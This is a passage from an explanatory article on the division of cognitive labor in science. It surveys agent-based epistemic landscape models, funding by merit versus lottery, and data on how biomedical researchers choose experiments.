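Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto knew about the discrepancy and studied it. They tried one kind of follower that moves only to visited patches of greater significance, as the published rule requires. A second kind may move to visited patches of equal significance, but never to one that it has visited itself. They think a scientist could have good reasons for such a move, for example if an approach that others have tried suits her laboratory better. The first kind made about 10 times as much progress as the original followers, and the second about 15 times as much. In mixed communities,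 the choice between the three kinds of follower mattered when mavericks made up 15 percent or less, and it mattered less and less as their share rose above that.

Both new kinds of follower also did better than the controls, and Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto conclude that with these rules, learning from others is more efficient than working alone. But their controls made about as little progress as the original ones, so the comparison was between improved followers and controls that were still slow. In the comparison by Alexander and colleagues, where both rules work as published, 100 controls explored 67 percent of the significant area and 100 followers explored 23 percent.

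Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also think mavericks open up paths for followers, but they report only the progress of whole communities. The separate counts by Alexander and colleagues are better evidence, and they show no such benefit. The replication is most useful as a warning about this kind of model. A difference of one character in the code changed the followers' performance tenfold, and nobody could have guessed the size of that effect from reading the rule.

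### Landscapes where beliefs depend on one another

The original map has two smooth hills, so a patch next to a good one is usually good too. Alexander and colleagues doubt that real research follows this pattern. A laboratory technique may be valuable in combination with one theory and useless with another. To represent this, they borrow the *NK landscape*, which biologists developed in the 1980s to study how the effect of one gene depends on others.

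In their version, a scientist's approach is a string of N digits, one for each scientific proposition. The digit is 1 if she believes the proposition and 0 if she does not. Some propositions belong to general theory and others concern details of laboratory work. The value of each belief depends on the K others closest to it in the string, which wraps around so that the first and last digits are neighbors. A larger K makes the landscape more *rugged*, meaning it has more minor peaks, where changing any one belief makes the approach worse even though much better approaches exist elsewhere.

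For a small illustration, let N be 4 and K be 2, so that a belief's value depends on its own digit and the digits on either side. In the full model each belief has its own table of values. Here all four share one, with made-up numbers:

| Left neighbor, belief, right neighbor | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the belief | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

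A scientist with the string 0000 gets 0.4 for every belief, so her approach averages 0.4. She tries changing her second belief, which gives her 0100. Her four beliefs now have the patterns 001, 010, 100 and 000, with values of 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The average rises to 0.5, so she keeps the change.

A colleague has the string 1010, which also has an average value of 0.5. He reads about her success and adopts the belief that improved her approach, which changes his string to 1110. His patterns are now 011, 111, 110 and 101, with values of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.1. His average falls to 0.4 because the effect of the new belief depends on his other beliefs, which differ from hers.

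The simulated scientists work in the same way. In each round, a scientist tests one belief chosen at random and keeps the change if it raises the value of the whole string. In the version with copying, everyone else then adopts any change that helped the scientist who found it, whether or not it helps them.

Alexander and colleagues first filled the tables with random numbers, so the value of one combination of beliefs was unrelated to the value of another. Copying then made almost no difference. For strings of 8 to 96 beliefs and many values of K, it never changed the average value that scientists reached after 1,000 rounds by more than 0.03. When K is zero, each belief has a fixed value of its own, so a lone scientist can find the best string by testing her beliefs one at a time and has nothing to gain from copying. When K is large, copied changes are about as likely to do harm as good.

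They then used a regular pattern, in which a belief is worth more if more of the beliefs around it have the same digit. In this pattern good approaches resemble one another, and copying helped. With 96 beliefs and a K of 8, copying cut the average number of steps from about 995 to 253 and raised the value slightly, from 0.90 to 0.93. The map with two hills is like this second kind of landscape, so its shape already favors scientists who learn from their neighbors.

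The best way to search therefore depends on the shape of the landscape, and scientists would have to explore a field thoroughly to learn its shape. Alexander and colleagues allow that there may be hints. For instance, learning from others seems promising when a problem breaks into separate parts or takes more skills than one person has. But they doubt that a model of this kind can show that real communities ought to mix strategies.

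They also describe, but did not simulate, a danger for mavericks. If scientists sometimes misjudge an approach, the first visitor to a peak may report finding nothing. Mavericks, who avoid explored patches, might then miss that peak for a very long time. A scientist who ignored the report, or who liked to repeat other people's work, would be more likely to find the mistake.

Pöyhönen objects that the NK simulations measure how close scientists come to the best set of beliefs, as though everyone were solving the same problem. On an epistemic landscape, different approaches complement one another, so a community that sends everyone to the highest peak has divided its labor badly. This is a fair objection to using the NK results to judge the division of labor, but it doesn't affect the point about terrain, which Pöyhönen's own simulations support.

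### Explorers and extractors

Thoma's paper appeared in the same issue of *Philosophy of Science* as the corrections. She noticed the followers' strange behavior from the published figures alone. A community of 400 followers had discovered little more than 1,000 patches in 500 cycles, or about three patches each. She blamed the design of the rule, which sends followers to places that others have already visited, although a second visit earns no credit in the model. She points out that the economist John Hicks followed Keynes's lead after reading the *General Theory* but did not write the book again. The coding error caused much of the trouble, but even the corrected followers explored the least, so her diagnosis was at least partly right.

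Thoma made two main changes to the model. No scientist deliberately repeats earlier work, and scientists can see and move farther than the next patch. She argues that the original limit to adjacent patches makes scientists implausibly shortsighted. If one cycle stands for two months, as she suggests, then under that limit scientists would know nothing about work they could be doing themselves four months later.

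Her two types differ in how close they like to stay to others' work. An *explorer* goes to the unvisited patch farthest from anything others have visited within its range. If nobody has visited any patch in range, it walks straight ahead and turns back only when the ground falls. An *extractor* finds the best patch a colleague has visited within its range and goes to the nearest unvisited patch beside it. If there is no earlier work in range, it picks an unvisited patch at random.

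Suppose an explorer and an extractor can each see only the eight patches around them. Colleagues have found significances of 0.2 to the northeast, 0.1 to the east, 0.1 to the southwest and 0 to the southeast. The explorer goes northwest, as far as possible from all four. The extractor goes north, next to the patch with 0.2.

Thoma measured how much of the landscape's total significance a community discovered, which depends on the number of patches discovered and their height. When the range was one patch, communities of explorers did best in the early rounds. After 50 rounds, 40 explorers had discovered 15 percent of the total, and an equal mixture of explorers and extractors had discovered 8 percent. The mixture pulled slightly ahead after about 300 rounds, but by then little was left to discover.

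With a range of three patches or more, the order changed to mixed communities first, extractors alone second and explorers alone last. The advantage of mixing grew as the range increased to ten, the longest limited range she tested. At that range, mixed communities were only somewhat better on average than extractors alone, but much more reliable. After 150 rounds, the standard deviation of the amount discovered was 12.5 percentage points for extractors alone and 3.1 points for a community with 40 percent explorers.

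Thoma's explanation is that extractors can profit from explorers only if they can see them. With a range of one, an extractor learns of a successful explorer only if the explorer passes right beside it. To check whether explorers' trails might instead be trapping the extractors, she let extractors jump over the trails when this seemed to happen. Mixing the two types still brought no clear benefit at short range.

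Thoma concludes from this that mixing strategies helps only when scientists are not too inflexible in choosing new topics and not too ignorant of work unlike their own. When scientists could see the whole map and move anywhere on it, mixed communities still did better than uniform ones, but all communities progressed more slowly than at a range of ten. Thoma thinks this was because the extractors neglected the lower hill once somebody had found the higher one. This resembles Kitcher's opening story, in which chemists with full information all join the favored theory.

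At a range of ten, extractors discovered more than four times as much significance per move as explorers, so a scientist who cared only about significant discoveries would rather be an extractor. Thoma suggests that fame and research grants, which tend to reward novelty, may persuade some scientists to explore. The credit system would then help maintain a mixture of strategies as well as a spread of approaches. This is plausible, but each scientist in her simulations has a fixed type, so the simulations cannot show whether such rewards would attract the right number of explorers.

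Thoma's results held on maps with three or four hills. She did not test rugged maps, or scientists who sometimes explore and sometimes extract. She mentions a 2014 model by Rogier De Langhe that does not use a landscape, in which all scientists weigh the benefits of developing existing theories against those of trying new ones. De Langhe argues that this flexible rule is ideal for maintaining the right variety of theories. If he is right, the explorers and extractors could be the same people at different times.

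### A landscape that runs out

Pöyhönen began by testing how much the mavericks' success depends on exploration taking no extra time. In a version of the original model, a scientist needed ten time steps to enter an unexplored patch. With this delay, a community with equal numbers of mavericks and followers reached high ground faster than one with only mavericks. Pairing the followers with corrected controls instead of mavericks worked slightly better still.

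Weisberg's own test of costs had mostly favored mavericks. But Pöyhönen changed the measure of success as well as the cost. He used scientists' average height on the landscape after 200 steps, and a community can score well on this measure by crowding onto one peak. This may partly explain the mixture's advantage.

His main model, the *broadcasting model*, accounts for crowding by having scientists deplete patches. In each step, a scientist extracts a fixed fraction of the significance left in a patch. If the fraction is 1 percent, a scientist who stays for 100 steps extracts about 63 percent of the patch's significance, and another 23 percent in the next 100 steps. This is the same curve as Kitcher's exponential return function, with time spent on an approach in place of the number of researchers. A second visitor to a patch, who added nothing in the original model, now adds something, but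 less than the first.

Scientists in this model know where all their colleagues are and how well they are doing, as if from journals and conferences. They differ only in how readily they follow one another. When a scientist is going downhill, she looks for the colleague who offers the largest gain in significance per step. If that rate exceeds her threshold, she heads toward him. Otherwise she climbs whatever slope is nearby.

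Suppose a scientist is on flat ground and a colleague is on top of a peak 1,000 units high, 50 steps away. She would gain 20 units per step by joining him. With a threshold of 1 she goes, but with a threshold of 100 she would go only if he were less than ten steps away. Pöyhönen calls scientists with thresholds near 1 social learners and those with thresholds near 100 individual learners.

The simulations put 50 scientists on a map with two large hills. In the rugged version, Pöyhönen added small bumps, which represent dead-end approaches that no small change can improve. The table shows how much of the total significance each community extracted. In the mixed communities, thresholds were spread evenly between 1 and 100.

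| Landscape | Share of a patch extracted per step | Individual learners | Social learners | Mixed thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 1% | 40.5% | 40.1% | 41.1% |
| 200 bumps | 0.1% | 0.9% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| 200 bumps | 1% | 7.4% | 14.6% | 12.8% |
| 200 bumps | 10% | 41.1% | 34.0% | 44.5% |

On the smooth map, the three communities did almost equally well. On the rugged map, individual learners got stuck on the bumps. Social learners escape more easily because they accept a temporary loss and cross a dip on the way to a successful colleague. But if patches run out quickly, a few people can exhaust a hill by themselves, leaving little for a crowd that arrives later.

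Over longer periods, social learners run into trouble because they gather on the first hill one of them finds. Once they have explored it, nobody knows where the other hill is, and on the rugged map they often failed to find it within 1,000 rounds. Pöyhönen therefore replaced 10 of 50 social learners with individual learners on a map with 100 bumps. The mixed community did clearly better after about 500 rounds, because one of the individual learners had usually stayed on the neglected hill and could guide the others to it. The best share of individual learners was 10 to 20 percent; with a larger share, too many scientists got stuck.

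Pöyhönen concludes that mixing strategies helps only when the problem is difficult enough, and that no rule works well on extremely rugged maps. This conflicts with Thoma's finding that mixing helps on smooth maps. The models differ in several ways. Thoma's scientists can jump to distant patches, while Pöyhönen's can only move to adjacent ones, and in her model the first visit to a patch extracts everything in it. Neither tested the other's rules, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

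### Mixed communities or moderate scientists

Neither test of mixing separates the effect of diversity from the effect of more moderate average behavior. A group of ten scientists in which two always work alone and eight always follow others may do better than ten loners or ten conformists. But its average behavior is also more moderate than that of either uniform group. Ten scientists who each worked alone 20 percent of the time might do just as well.

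Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy tested this in *Tolerance for failure unleashes the benefits of cognitive diversity*. They rebuilt the broadcasting model with 40 scientists on a map of 40 by 40 patches, and compared communities in which every scientist had the same threshold with communities in which thresholds varied around that value. Across 3,000 runs, with three levels of ruggedness and five average thresholds, the two kinds of community did about equally well.

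The average threshold did matter on the more rugged maps. Communities of ready followers found one hill and seldom looked for the second, while those with middling or fairly high thresholds found both more often. Sulik and colleagues infer that earlier modelers had mistaken the value of moderate independence for the value of diversity.

The test is a good one, but it included no true loners. Even its most independent scientists would follow a colleague who offered one unit of gain for each step of travel. Pöyhönen's best communities contained a few people who almost never followed anyone, and they might do something that a uniformly moderate community cannot. Sulik and colleagues left such people out because they doubt that real scientists are so immune to influence.

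Sulik and colleagues then added a tolerance for failure, which the earlier models lacked. In the broadcasting model, a scientist reconsiders her direction as soon as she starts to go downhill. In the new version, scientists accept a certain loss at each step before they change course, so they can cross a dip without anyone to follow. With this tolerance, diverse communities could do better than uniform ones with the same average threshold, but diversity made no difference without it.

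All these rebuilds keep the original model's assumption that scientists with the same evidence always agree on how good each approach is. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* objects to this assumption. Kuhn's chemists had the same evidence but disagreed, and on a landscape each side would see hills in different places. Such disagreement might spread scientists out even if they all searched by the same rule.

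### Spread of approaches or diversity of strategies

A spread of approaches does better in every version of the model, largely because of how the designers scored visits to patches. A second visit to a patch counts for nothing in the original model and in Thoma's, and for less than the first in Pöyhönen's, so a community that crowds together must do badly. The simulations also show how crowding comes about. Pöyhönen's social learners lose sight of the second hill while they exhaust the first, and Thoma's extractors neglect the lower hill when they can see the whole map.

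The corrected controls and the repelling swarm also show that a community can spread out without any *diversity of strategies*. In each model, all the agents follow the same rule, and they explore most of the significant area. Kitcher's prize-seekers likewise all reason in the same way and still divide between two approaches.

The case for diversity of strategies rests on three results. Thoma found a benefit when scientists could see at least three patches away, and Pöyhönen found a benefit on moderately rugged maps when 10 to 20 percent of the community worked alone. Both compared mixed communities with extreme ones, so moderation, rather than diversity, might explain some or all of the benefit. Sulik and colleagues made a comparison that rules out this explanation, but they found the benefit only among scientists who tolerate failure.

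Several other findings support neither conclusion. The gain that followers originally seemed to get from added mavericks disappeared once the code was corrected. The NK simulations show when copying a colleague's improvement helps, but the scientists in them all search by the same rule and get no credit for being in different places. The FreePascal replication mainly shows how much the results depend on the exact wording of a rule.

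The evidence therefore supports spreading researchers out more strongly than it supports recruiting different types of researcher. But even the simplest way of spreading them out, a rule to keep away from colleagues, has so far been shown to work only on a smooth landscape with two hills.

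## When one director or funder makes the allocation

Kitcher imagines a philosopher-monarch who knows how promising every approach is and can assign any researcher to any of them. Science has no such ruler, so Kitcher leaves the division of labor to scientists' own choices.

In *Some Remarks on the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Viola thinks this is hasty, because science does have funding agencies and few scientists can work without money. The philosopher Alvin Goldman made the same objection to Kitcher in 1999. Peirce offered his 1879 model, which Kitcher's resembles, as advice to a real superintendent who had to divide resources among scientists.

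Viola's example is the Human Brain Project, one of the European Commission's two flagship research projects. It mainly aimed to simulate a brain on computers, working up from single neurons. Many neuroscientists thought this premature, and in July 2014 almost 800 European scientists signed an open letter asking the Commission to reconsider how it divided the money. They wanted it to keep supporting cognitive neuroscience, which mostly works down from functions such as memory. As Viola points out, this resembles Kitcher's choice between building models of a molecule and studying it with X-rays, except that a funder was choosing.

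Unlike a monarch, a funder cannot order anyone to use a method and can only make it more attractive. Its influence is greatest over scientists on temporary contracts, whose jobs often depend on a particular project, and over fields where nobody can work without expensive equipment.

### Whether scientists explore enough on their own

Computer simulations by Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) give a reason to want some direction of research. In *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, they challenge the common view that science does best when institutions leave scientists to their own devices, a condition they call the "scientific state of nature."

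Bedessem (2019), in *The division of cognitive labor: two missing dimensions of the debate*, describes a model in which scientists choose between a safe line of research, which has produced the best results on average so far, and a risky one whose value they know little about. The risky line is sometimes better, but if each scientist chooses the line with the best record, the community neglects it and achieves less than it could.

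An example with invented numbers shows one way this can happen. The safe line yields 10 a year. The risky line has a 10 percent chance of yielding 14 a year and otherwise yields 8, and a scientist has to work on it for a year to find out which. Her expected yield for that year is 8.6, which is 1.4 less than the safe line would give her. If the risky line turns out to yield 14, she gains 4 in each of her three remaining years, so her expected gain is 0.1 × 4 × 3 = 1.2. That is less than the expected loss of 1.4, so she stays with the safe line. But 100 scientists could all use her result, for a combined expected gain of 120, and each of them would prefer that someone else try the risky line.

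Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that funders should sometimes encourage unpopular, risky science. This is a good reason to fund exploration, but the money doesn't have to come from a single director. It also helps only if the funder chooses differently from the scientists, and a funder who ranks proposals by past results will pick the safe approach too.

### Funding by merit and funding by lottery

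Avin, in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, added a central funder to the epistemic landscape. His map has many hills of random size, about one for every 100 patches, and one scientist for every 200. Each step of the simulation is a year, and grants last from two to seven years. Scientists work alone on the patch for which they have funding. Every year the following happens:

1. Scientists whose grants have ended add the significance of their patch to the community's total. They then apply to work on the highest patch next to it.
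2. New scientists apply from random places on the map.
3. The funder awards as many grants as have just ended, which lets about one applicant in five succeed.
4. Applicants who get nothing leave the simulation.

Avin compares five ways of choosing the winners. "Visible merit" is his stand-in for peer review.

| Rule | Who gets the grants |
|---|---|
| Perfect merit | Applicants with the most significant projects, wherever they are |
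| Visible merit | Applicants with the most significant projects among those close to past or present work |
| Lottery | Applicants chosen at random |
| Old boys | The original scientists, with no newcomers |
| Triage | Half by visible merit, half by lottery among projects the funder cannot assess |

The landscape changes as scientists work on it. When a project is finished, its patch drops to zero significance, because nobody gains from making the same discovery twice. In some runs, an important discovery also lowers the surrounding patches, because similar projects are now less novel, and adds a new hill at a random place to represent a new avenue of research. Avin counts a discovery as important if its significance is more than 70 percent of the highest on the map.

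He compares the total significance each community has gathered after 50 years, averaged over five runs. The units are arbitrary, so the ranking of the rules matters more than their scores. When the only change was that finished patches lost their significance, perfect merit did best, by varying margins. With all three changes, the lottery and triage did about as well as perfect merit on large maps, and the lottery did much better than visible merit.

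*Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, an earlier version of the paper, reports results for two map sizes. On a map of 50 by 50 patches, visible merit, old boys and the lottery did about equally well, with the lottery slightly behind because it ignores what earlier projects have revealed. On a map of 500 by 500, the lottery was far ahead because new hills usually appeared where the funder could not see them. The number of scientists grew more slowly than the map, so thinner coverage may explain part of the difference. The later paper keeps the density of scientists constant and still finds that the choice of rule matters on maps of 100 by 100 or more.

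A map of that size has 10,000 possible projects. Avin thinks this is, if anything, too few for a broad topic like the search for new cancer therapies, but too many for a very specialized one. A funder of a narrow field therefore has less reason to use a lottery.

The lottery's success also depends on how little of the map the funder can judge. In most of Avin's runs, each project lets the funder judge the 21 patches within two steps of it. With one scientist for every 200 patches, the funder can at first judge only about a tenth of the map. Under visible merit, it therefore rejects about nine in ten newcomers, however good their projects are. If it could see five steps, it could judge almost two-fifths of the map from the start.

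Avin bases the short range on an experiment by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues, in which reviewers scored proposals highest when about half of their key terms were new to the literature. Scores fell steeply when more than 70 percent were new. Avin assumes that neighboring patches are 50 to 70 percent similar and infers that reviewers would reject almost anything three steps from earlier work. He estimates 6 to 25 percent similarity at that distance, but multiplying the neighbor similarity over three steps gives about 13 to 34 percent, so a few of these proposals might pass review. This doesn't affect his main result, because the lottery beat visible merit whether the funder saw two steps or three. Triage did better than visible merit even at four or five steps.

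Under perfect merit, the funder knows the present significance of every project, as Kitcher's monarch does, but ranks the projects one by one, ignoring where other scientists are working. It may fund several neighbors on the same hill, and the first important discovery then lowers the value of the others' work. This may be why perfect merit loses its lead when discoveries affect the patches around them. Kitcher's monarch would judge each project by what it adds to the rest. Avin leaves such a rule for future work and doubts that a real agency could measure diversity well enough to use it.

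Other assumptions in the model also favor the lottery. All scientists are equally able, and every project delivers its full significance. Michael Polanyi defended peer review in 1962 as protection against "cranks and dabblers", but Avin's model includes none. The philosopher Donald Gillies, who supports random selection, replies that losing a rare original idea does more harm than funding some poor ones. The simulations cannot settle that dispute because their lotteries never fund incompetent work. Avin also acknowledges that his changes to the landscape give newcomers an advantage, because they lower the value of familiar places and raise it in distant ones. Researchers in the model don't gain skill with experience, which could offset that advantage.

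An agency that has to justify each grant to taxpayers might prefer to fund by visible merit, even if the community learns less over 50 years. Funding by visible merit led to more renewals than the lottery did. It also protected better against very poor projects when only finished patches lost their significance, but this advantage almost disappeared with all three changes.

Some funders already select grants partly by lottery. *Mavericks and Lotteries* (Avin 2018) lists the Explorer Grants of New Zealand's Health Research Council, New Zealand's Seed Projects, and the Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" grants, all of which aim to encourage novel ideas.

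### Conservatism in large institutions

In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, Kyle Stanford discusses the problem that scientists may accept a theory because it beats every rival they know, even though there is a better one that nobody has thought of yet. He argues that the professionalization of science, peer review and the growth of Big Science have made unorthodox theorizing increasingly difficult, whereas some philosophers think modern scientific communities are less vulnerable to this problem than earlier ones.

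*Changing Incentives and the Closing of the Scientific Mind*, a conference talk, makes a similar argument about money. After the Second World War, scientists increasingly had to compete for project grants judged by their peers. According to the talk, this reduced both their incentives and their freedom to pursue really new theories. A scientist who needs approval before she starts has to describe her idea in terms that established colleagues find convincing.

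This is a serious objection to giving a funder more control, and it raises a problem that Avin's model leaves out. Avin's newcomers apply from every part of the map, so a lottery can always select some from unexplored places. If scientists stop developing ideas that they don't expect anyone to fund, neither a lottery nor a wise director can select those ideas. But Stanford's argument is about how science has changed over time, and it doesn't compare one large funder with several smaller ones. Several agencies that all rely on peer review might be as conservative as a single funder.

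Kummerfeld and Zollman attribute caution to scientists' own choices, while Stanford attributes much of it to institutions. These explanations are compatible. A funder could correct scientists' reluctance to explore, or reinforce it by asking the same scientists which proposals deserve money.

How much the conservatism matters depends partly on how good present theories are. Dellsén's *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?* discusses Stanford's further argument that people who think our best theories are approximately true have little reason to encourage radical alternatives. Even so, a large enough loss from uniting behind a false theory can justify keeping some researchers on its rival, as in the ulcer example.

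### One evaluator or five

Suppose a long shot deserves funding, but each evaluator has only a 20 percent chance of recognizing this. A single director then funds it 20 percent of the time. If five funders judge it independently, the chance that they all reject it is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so at least one funds it about 67 percent of the time.

The whole gain from having five funders comes from their independence. If they consult the same reviewers, or learned the same standards from the same teachers, they may all see the merit or all miss it. The chance of funding is then 20 percent, as with one director. If they share a single judgment half the time and judge independently the other half, the chance is 44 percent.

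Avin (2018), in *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds*, describes a study by Nicholas Graves and colleagues of individual reviewers' scores for 2,705 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. They repeatedly drew new sets of scores from each panel's scores to see how much the average might vary by chance. About 9 percent of proposals were above the funding line in every draw, 61 percent were below it in every draw, and 29 percent were above it in some draws and below it in others. For that 29 percent, a second funder with different reviewers could well reach a different decision.

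But the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues suggests that unfamiliar proposals mainly suffer from a bias that reviewers share. Reviewers disagreed about as much over these proposals as over familiar ones. Five funders may therefore be less independent when they judge long shots, where a second opinion would be especially useful. The 67 percent is best read as what a community could gain if its funders judged independently.

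Even a long shot that finds a funder may get too little funding. Suppose the director would assign 25 researchers to it, but each of the five funders can pay for only five. The table uses Kitcher's two return functions, both with a ceiling of 0.3. We set k to 0.05 for diminishing returns, and the approach needs 30 researchers to reach its ceiling when there is a critical mass.

| Funders who back the long shot | How often this happens | Researchers | Chance of success, diminishing returns | Chance of success, critical mass |
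|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.8% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 5 | 6.6% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 10 | 11.8% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 15 | 15.8% | 15.0% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 20 | 19.0% | 22.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 25 | 21.4% | 27.8% |

With diminishing returns, the long shot succeeds 6.1 percent of the time under five funders and 4.3 percent under one director. When it needs a critical mass of researchers, it succeeds 3.4 percent of the time under five funders and 5.6 percent under the director. Both arrangements pay for five researchers on average. The director rarely notices the long shot but supports it adequately when that happens, while the five funders usually notice it but may give it a team too small to succeed.

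Sakamoto's *Is lottery a better way of resource distribution than baseline funding* extends Avin's model to compare a lottery with baseline funding, which pays every scientist a small, steady sum. Baseline funding should help long-term research, because nobody has to stop when a grant runs out. But it may not help an approach that needs a large instrument, unless scientists can pool their shares.

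Several funders also back more bad ideas than a single director does. If each has a 5 percent chance of seeing merit in a worthless long shot, at least one of the five will fund it 23 percent of the time. But each funder who backs it wastes only a fifth as much as the director would, so the expected waste is the same.

A director can get much of the benefit of five funders by asking five people and letting any one of them approve a project. Requiring a majority would work worse than relying on a single evaluator, because if the five judge independently, three or more of them see the long shot's merit only 6 percent of the time. The director has to let people fund projects that most of their colleagues would reject, much as Kitcher's laboratory heads can commit their own groups to an unpopular approach.

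### Moving researchers between approaches

The monarch can also assign scientists to methods. This presumes that scientists can change methods without losing time, efficiency or money, which Viola calls the "Painless Transferability Assumption". Even a skilled X-ray chemist might need a few weeks to prepare her laboratory and read the literature before she could build models. Learning a new kind of experiment can take months. If Kuhn is right, some scientists never manage to give up the theory they were trained in.

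These difficulties reduce how much a director can achieve, but moving researchers can still help. In the usual example with 100 researchers, suppose that they all begin on the favored approach and that anyone who moves to the long shot is only half as productive there as a specialist. The director does best by moving about half of them, which raises the chance of an answer from 0.50 to 0.67. With specialists already trained for both approaches, the chance would have been 0.74.

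Viola concludes that a community works most efficiently when its scientists seldom switch approaches, and that the best time to divide them is during training and hiring. New scientists have to learn some method anyway, so teaching them different ones is easier than retraining them later. A director can encourage several approaches by supporting different kinds of doctoral program, or a single approach by making training uniform.

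Kitcher's monarch can respond to Lavoisier's experiment immediately, but a director who relies on training has the harder task of guessing years ahead how many specialists each approach will need. Mistakes can also persist. Viola doubts that an astronomer who believes the Earth goes around the Sun would hire one who believes the opposite, so an early choice of professors may determine who is available to disagree a generation later.

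### Whether the models can guide a funder

Bedessem thinks models of the division of cognitive labor are poor guides to research policy because they are unclear about what the community is dividing. They treat theories, methods and whole research programs as interchangeable, although scientific work consists of tasks within larger tasks, and many tasks serve several purposes.

In a version of his example, scientists want to treat a new bacterial disease and could look for an antibiotic or try either of two vaccines. Both vaccines depend on a technique for extracting proteins from bacteria, which currently works badly. A funder who compares the three treatments will favor the antibiotic. A funder who compares the antibiotic with improving the technique may prefer the technique, because improving it would help with both vaccines and with work in immunology and biochemistry. The best allocation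 therefore depends on which tasks the funder compares.

Other subjects may not fit the models at all. Genetics, neuroscience and the study of social environments may each explain part of why a person behaves in a certain way, rather than competing to give the same answer. Even a marginal approach may reveal a cause that the others miss. Kitcher's return functions assign each approach its own chance of success, so they cannot represent explanations that depend on one another.

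Bedessem applies this criticism to both arguments about funders. If too many scientists work on a safe vaccine, they might waste effort on the disease but learn about a protein that matters to other fields, so Kummerfeld and Zollman need to explain more clearly when to follow their advice about risky science. Avin's lottery makes sense when funders cannot tell how significant a project is. Bedessem thinks funders could judge the significance of more projects if they considered how each project's parts could be useful elsewhere, and suggests that the case for a lottery might then disappear.

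That last step seems too strong. Many laboratories' need for better protein extraction is a good reason to pay for it, but a funder can't tell from this whether the vaccine will work. Bedessem himself would have each scientist choose a limited number of colleagues' projects to mark, and would fund those with the best average. This would draw on far more knowledge than a small panel has, but a long shot whose merit only one scientist in five can see would still get a poor average.

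His example does suggest an advantage that a director has even without unusual foresight. Suppose improving the extraction technique would take one researcher ten years and save four years of a researcher's time in each of five research programs. No program would save enough time to justify doing the work alone, but together they would save twenty years, twice what the work takes. A director responsible for all five has an obvious reason to fund it, while five separate funders would first have to agree on how to split the cost.

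## What data on real research communities show

Most support for the models so far comes from simulations and invented examples, but several research groups have looked for evidence in records of real papers, experiments and grants.

### How biomedical scientists choose experiments

*Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, 2015) treats biomedical knowledge as a network of molecules. Two molecules are linked if a paper or patent has connected them, for example by reporting that a drug binds to a protein. The study uses millions of papers and patents spanning 30 years. It measures a molecule's importance by its number of links, and an experiment's difficulty by how far apart its two molecules are in the network.

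Rzhetsky and colleagues first inferred the strategy that best explains which links scientists published. They described strategies with five parameters, such as a preference for molecules that already have many links, according to the science writer Philip Ball. They then simulated thousands of alternatives on a sample of the network. They counted a strategy as more efficient if it needed fewer experiments to find a given share of the links now known.

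Real scientists mostly added to what they knew about important molecules, and this preference grew stronger over time. This approach works well in a new field, where many such experiments succeed, but is inefficient in a mature one. According to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), the efficient strategies instead involved more risk and more distant connections as the field matured. Rzhetsky and colleagues also found that publishing failed experiments would substantially speed up discovery.

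An example with invented numbers shows why unpublished failures do more harm in a mature field. Suppose 20 of 100 pairs of molecules are linked, and scientists test pairs at random but skip any whose result they have read. If journals publish every result, finding the first 10 links takes about 48 experiments on average. If journals publish only successes, it takes about 64, because scientists repeat one another's failures. Finding 18 of the 20 links takes about 87 experiments when journals publish every result and 186 when they publish only successes.

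The simulations count a link as a discovery only if real scientists eventually found it. Those scientists looked mainly around important molecules, so this rule probably undercounts discoveries from distant searches and is unlikely to explain why the riskier strategies did better. The simulations also count every link equally, which is a more serious problem. Ball points out that a scientist can do very useful work on how a known drug acts without adding any link. The study is good evidence that scientists could map the network faster, though doing so would not always produce more valuable research.

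Other data also show scientists returning to familiar subjects. *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* compares the order in which biologists discovered interactions between yeast proteins with a random order. By 1995 the discovered interactions involved 390 genes, compared with about 655 if the order had been random. *The clinical trials puzzle* finds that drug developers also keep returning to proteins tested in earlier trials. Only about 21 new proteins a year become targets, and a single protein has been the target of 175 drugs, or 17 percent of the total.

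Some of this crowding may be sensible. A protein that has already led to one successful drug is a more promising target than a random one, and a second drug may suit patients who cannot take the first. These studies show that scientists behave rather like Weisberg and Muldoon's followers. They don't show how many scientists should have worked on something else, because a random order is not the community optimum.

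The crowding may occur partly because scientists see only part of their field, as Muldoon and Weisberg assume. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* finds that scientists have connected only a small percentage of the known facts about compounds, genes and diseases. They make discoveries faster when the facts started out close together in the citation network. But the study notes that many of the missing combinations may have failed or interested nobody.

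### What unusual work costs and earns

The same group at Chicago asked whether taking risks benefits the individual scientist. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013, published in the *American Sociological Review* in 2015), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans analyzed almost 6.5 million abstracts, which mention about 181,000 chemicals. They sorted the links between chemicals in each paper into "repeat" links, which earlier papers had reported, "new" links between known chemicals, and "jumps", which involve a chemical nobody had studied before.

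Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 percent of published links between chemicals were repeats, 12.4 percent were new, and 1.8 percent were jumps. These shares hardly changed, although the ratio of possible new links to known links rose from 22 to 188. Foster and colleagues take this as a sign that scientists increasingly concentrate on established knowledge. That standard seems too demanding, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of chemicals. A community would need an enormous increase in people or money to keep exploring the same fraction of them.

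Riskier papers received more citations on average, but their citations also varied more. To judge whether the extra citations are worth the risk, Foster and colleagues calculated the chance of success at which each riskier kind of project would match a repeat project's expected citations. A new project would need at least 76 percent of a repeat project's chance of success, and a jump would need 65 percent. The table applies these ratios to a repeat project with an illustrative 80 percent chance of success.

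| Kind of project | Average citations if published | Chance of success at which it pays equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8.38 | 80% |
| New | 11.00 | 61% |
| Jump | 12.90 | 52% |

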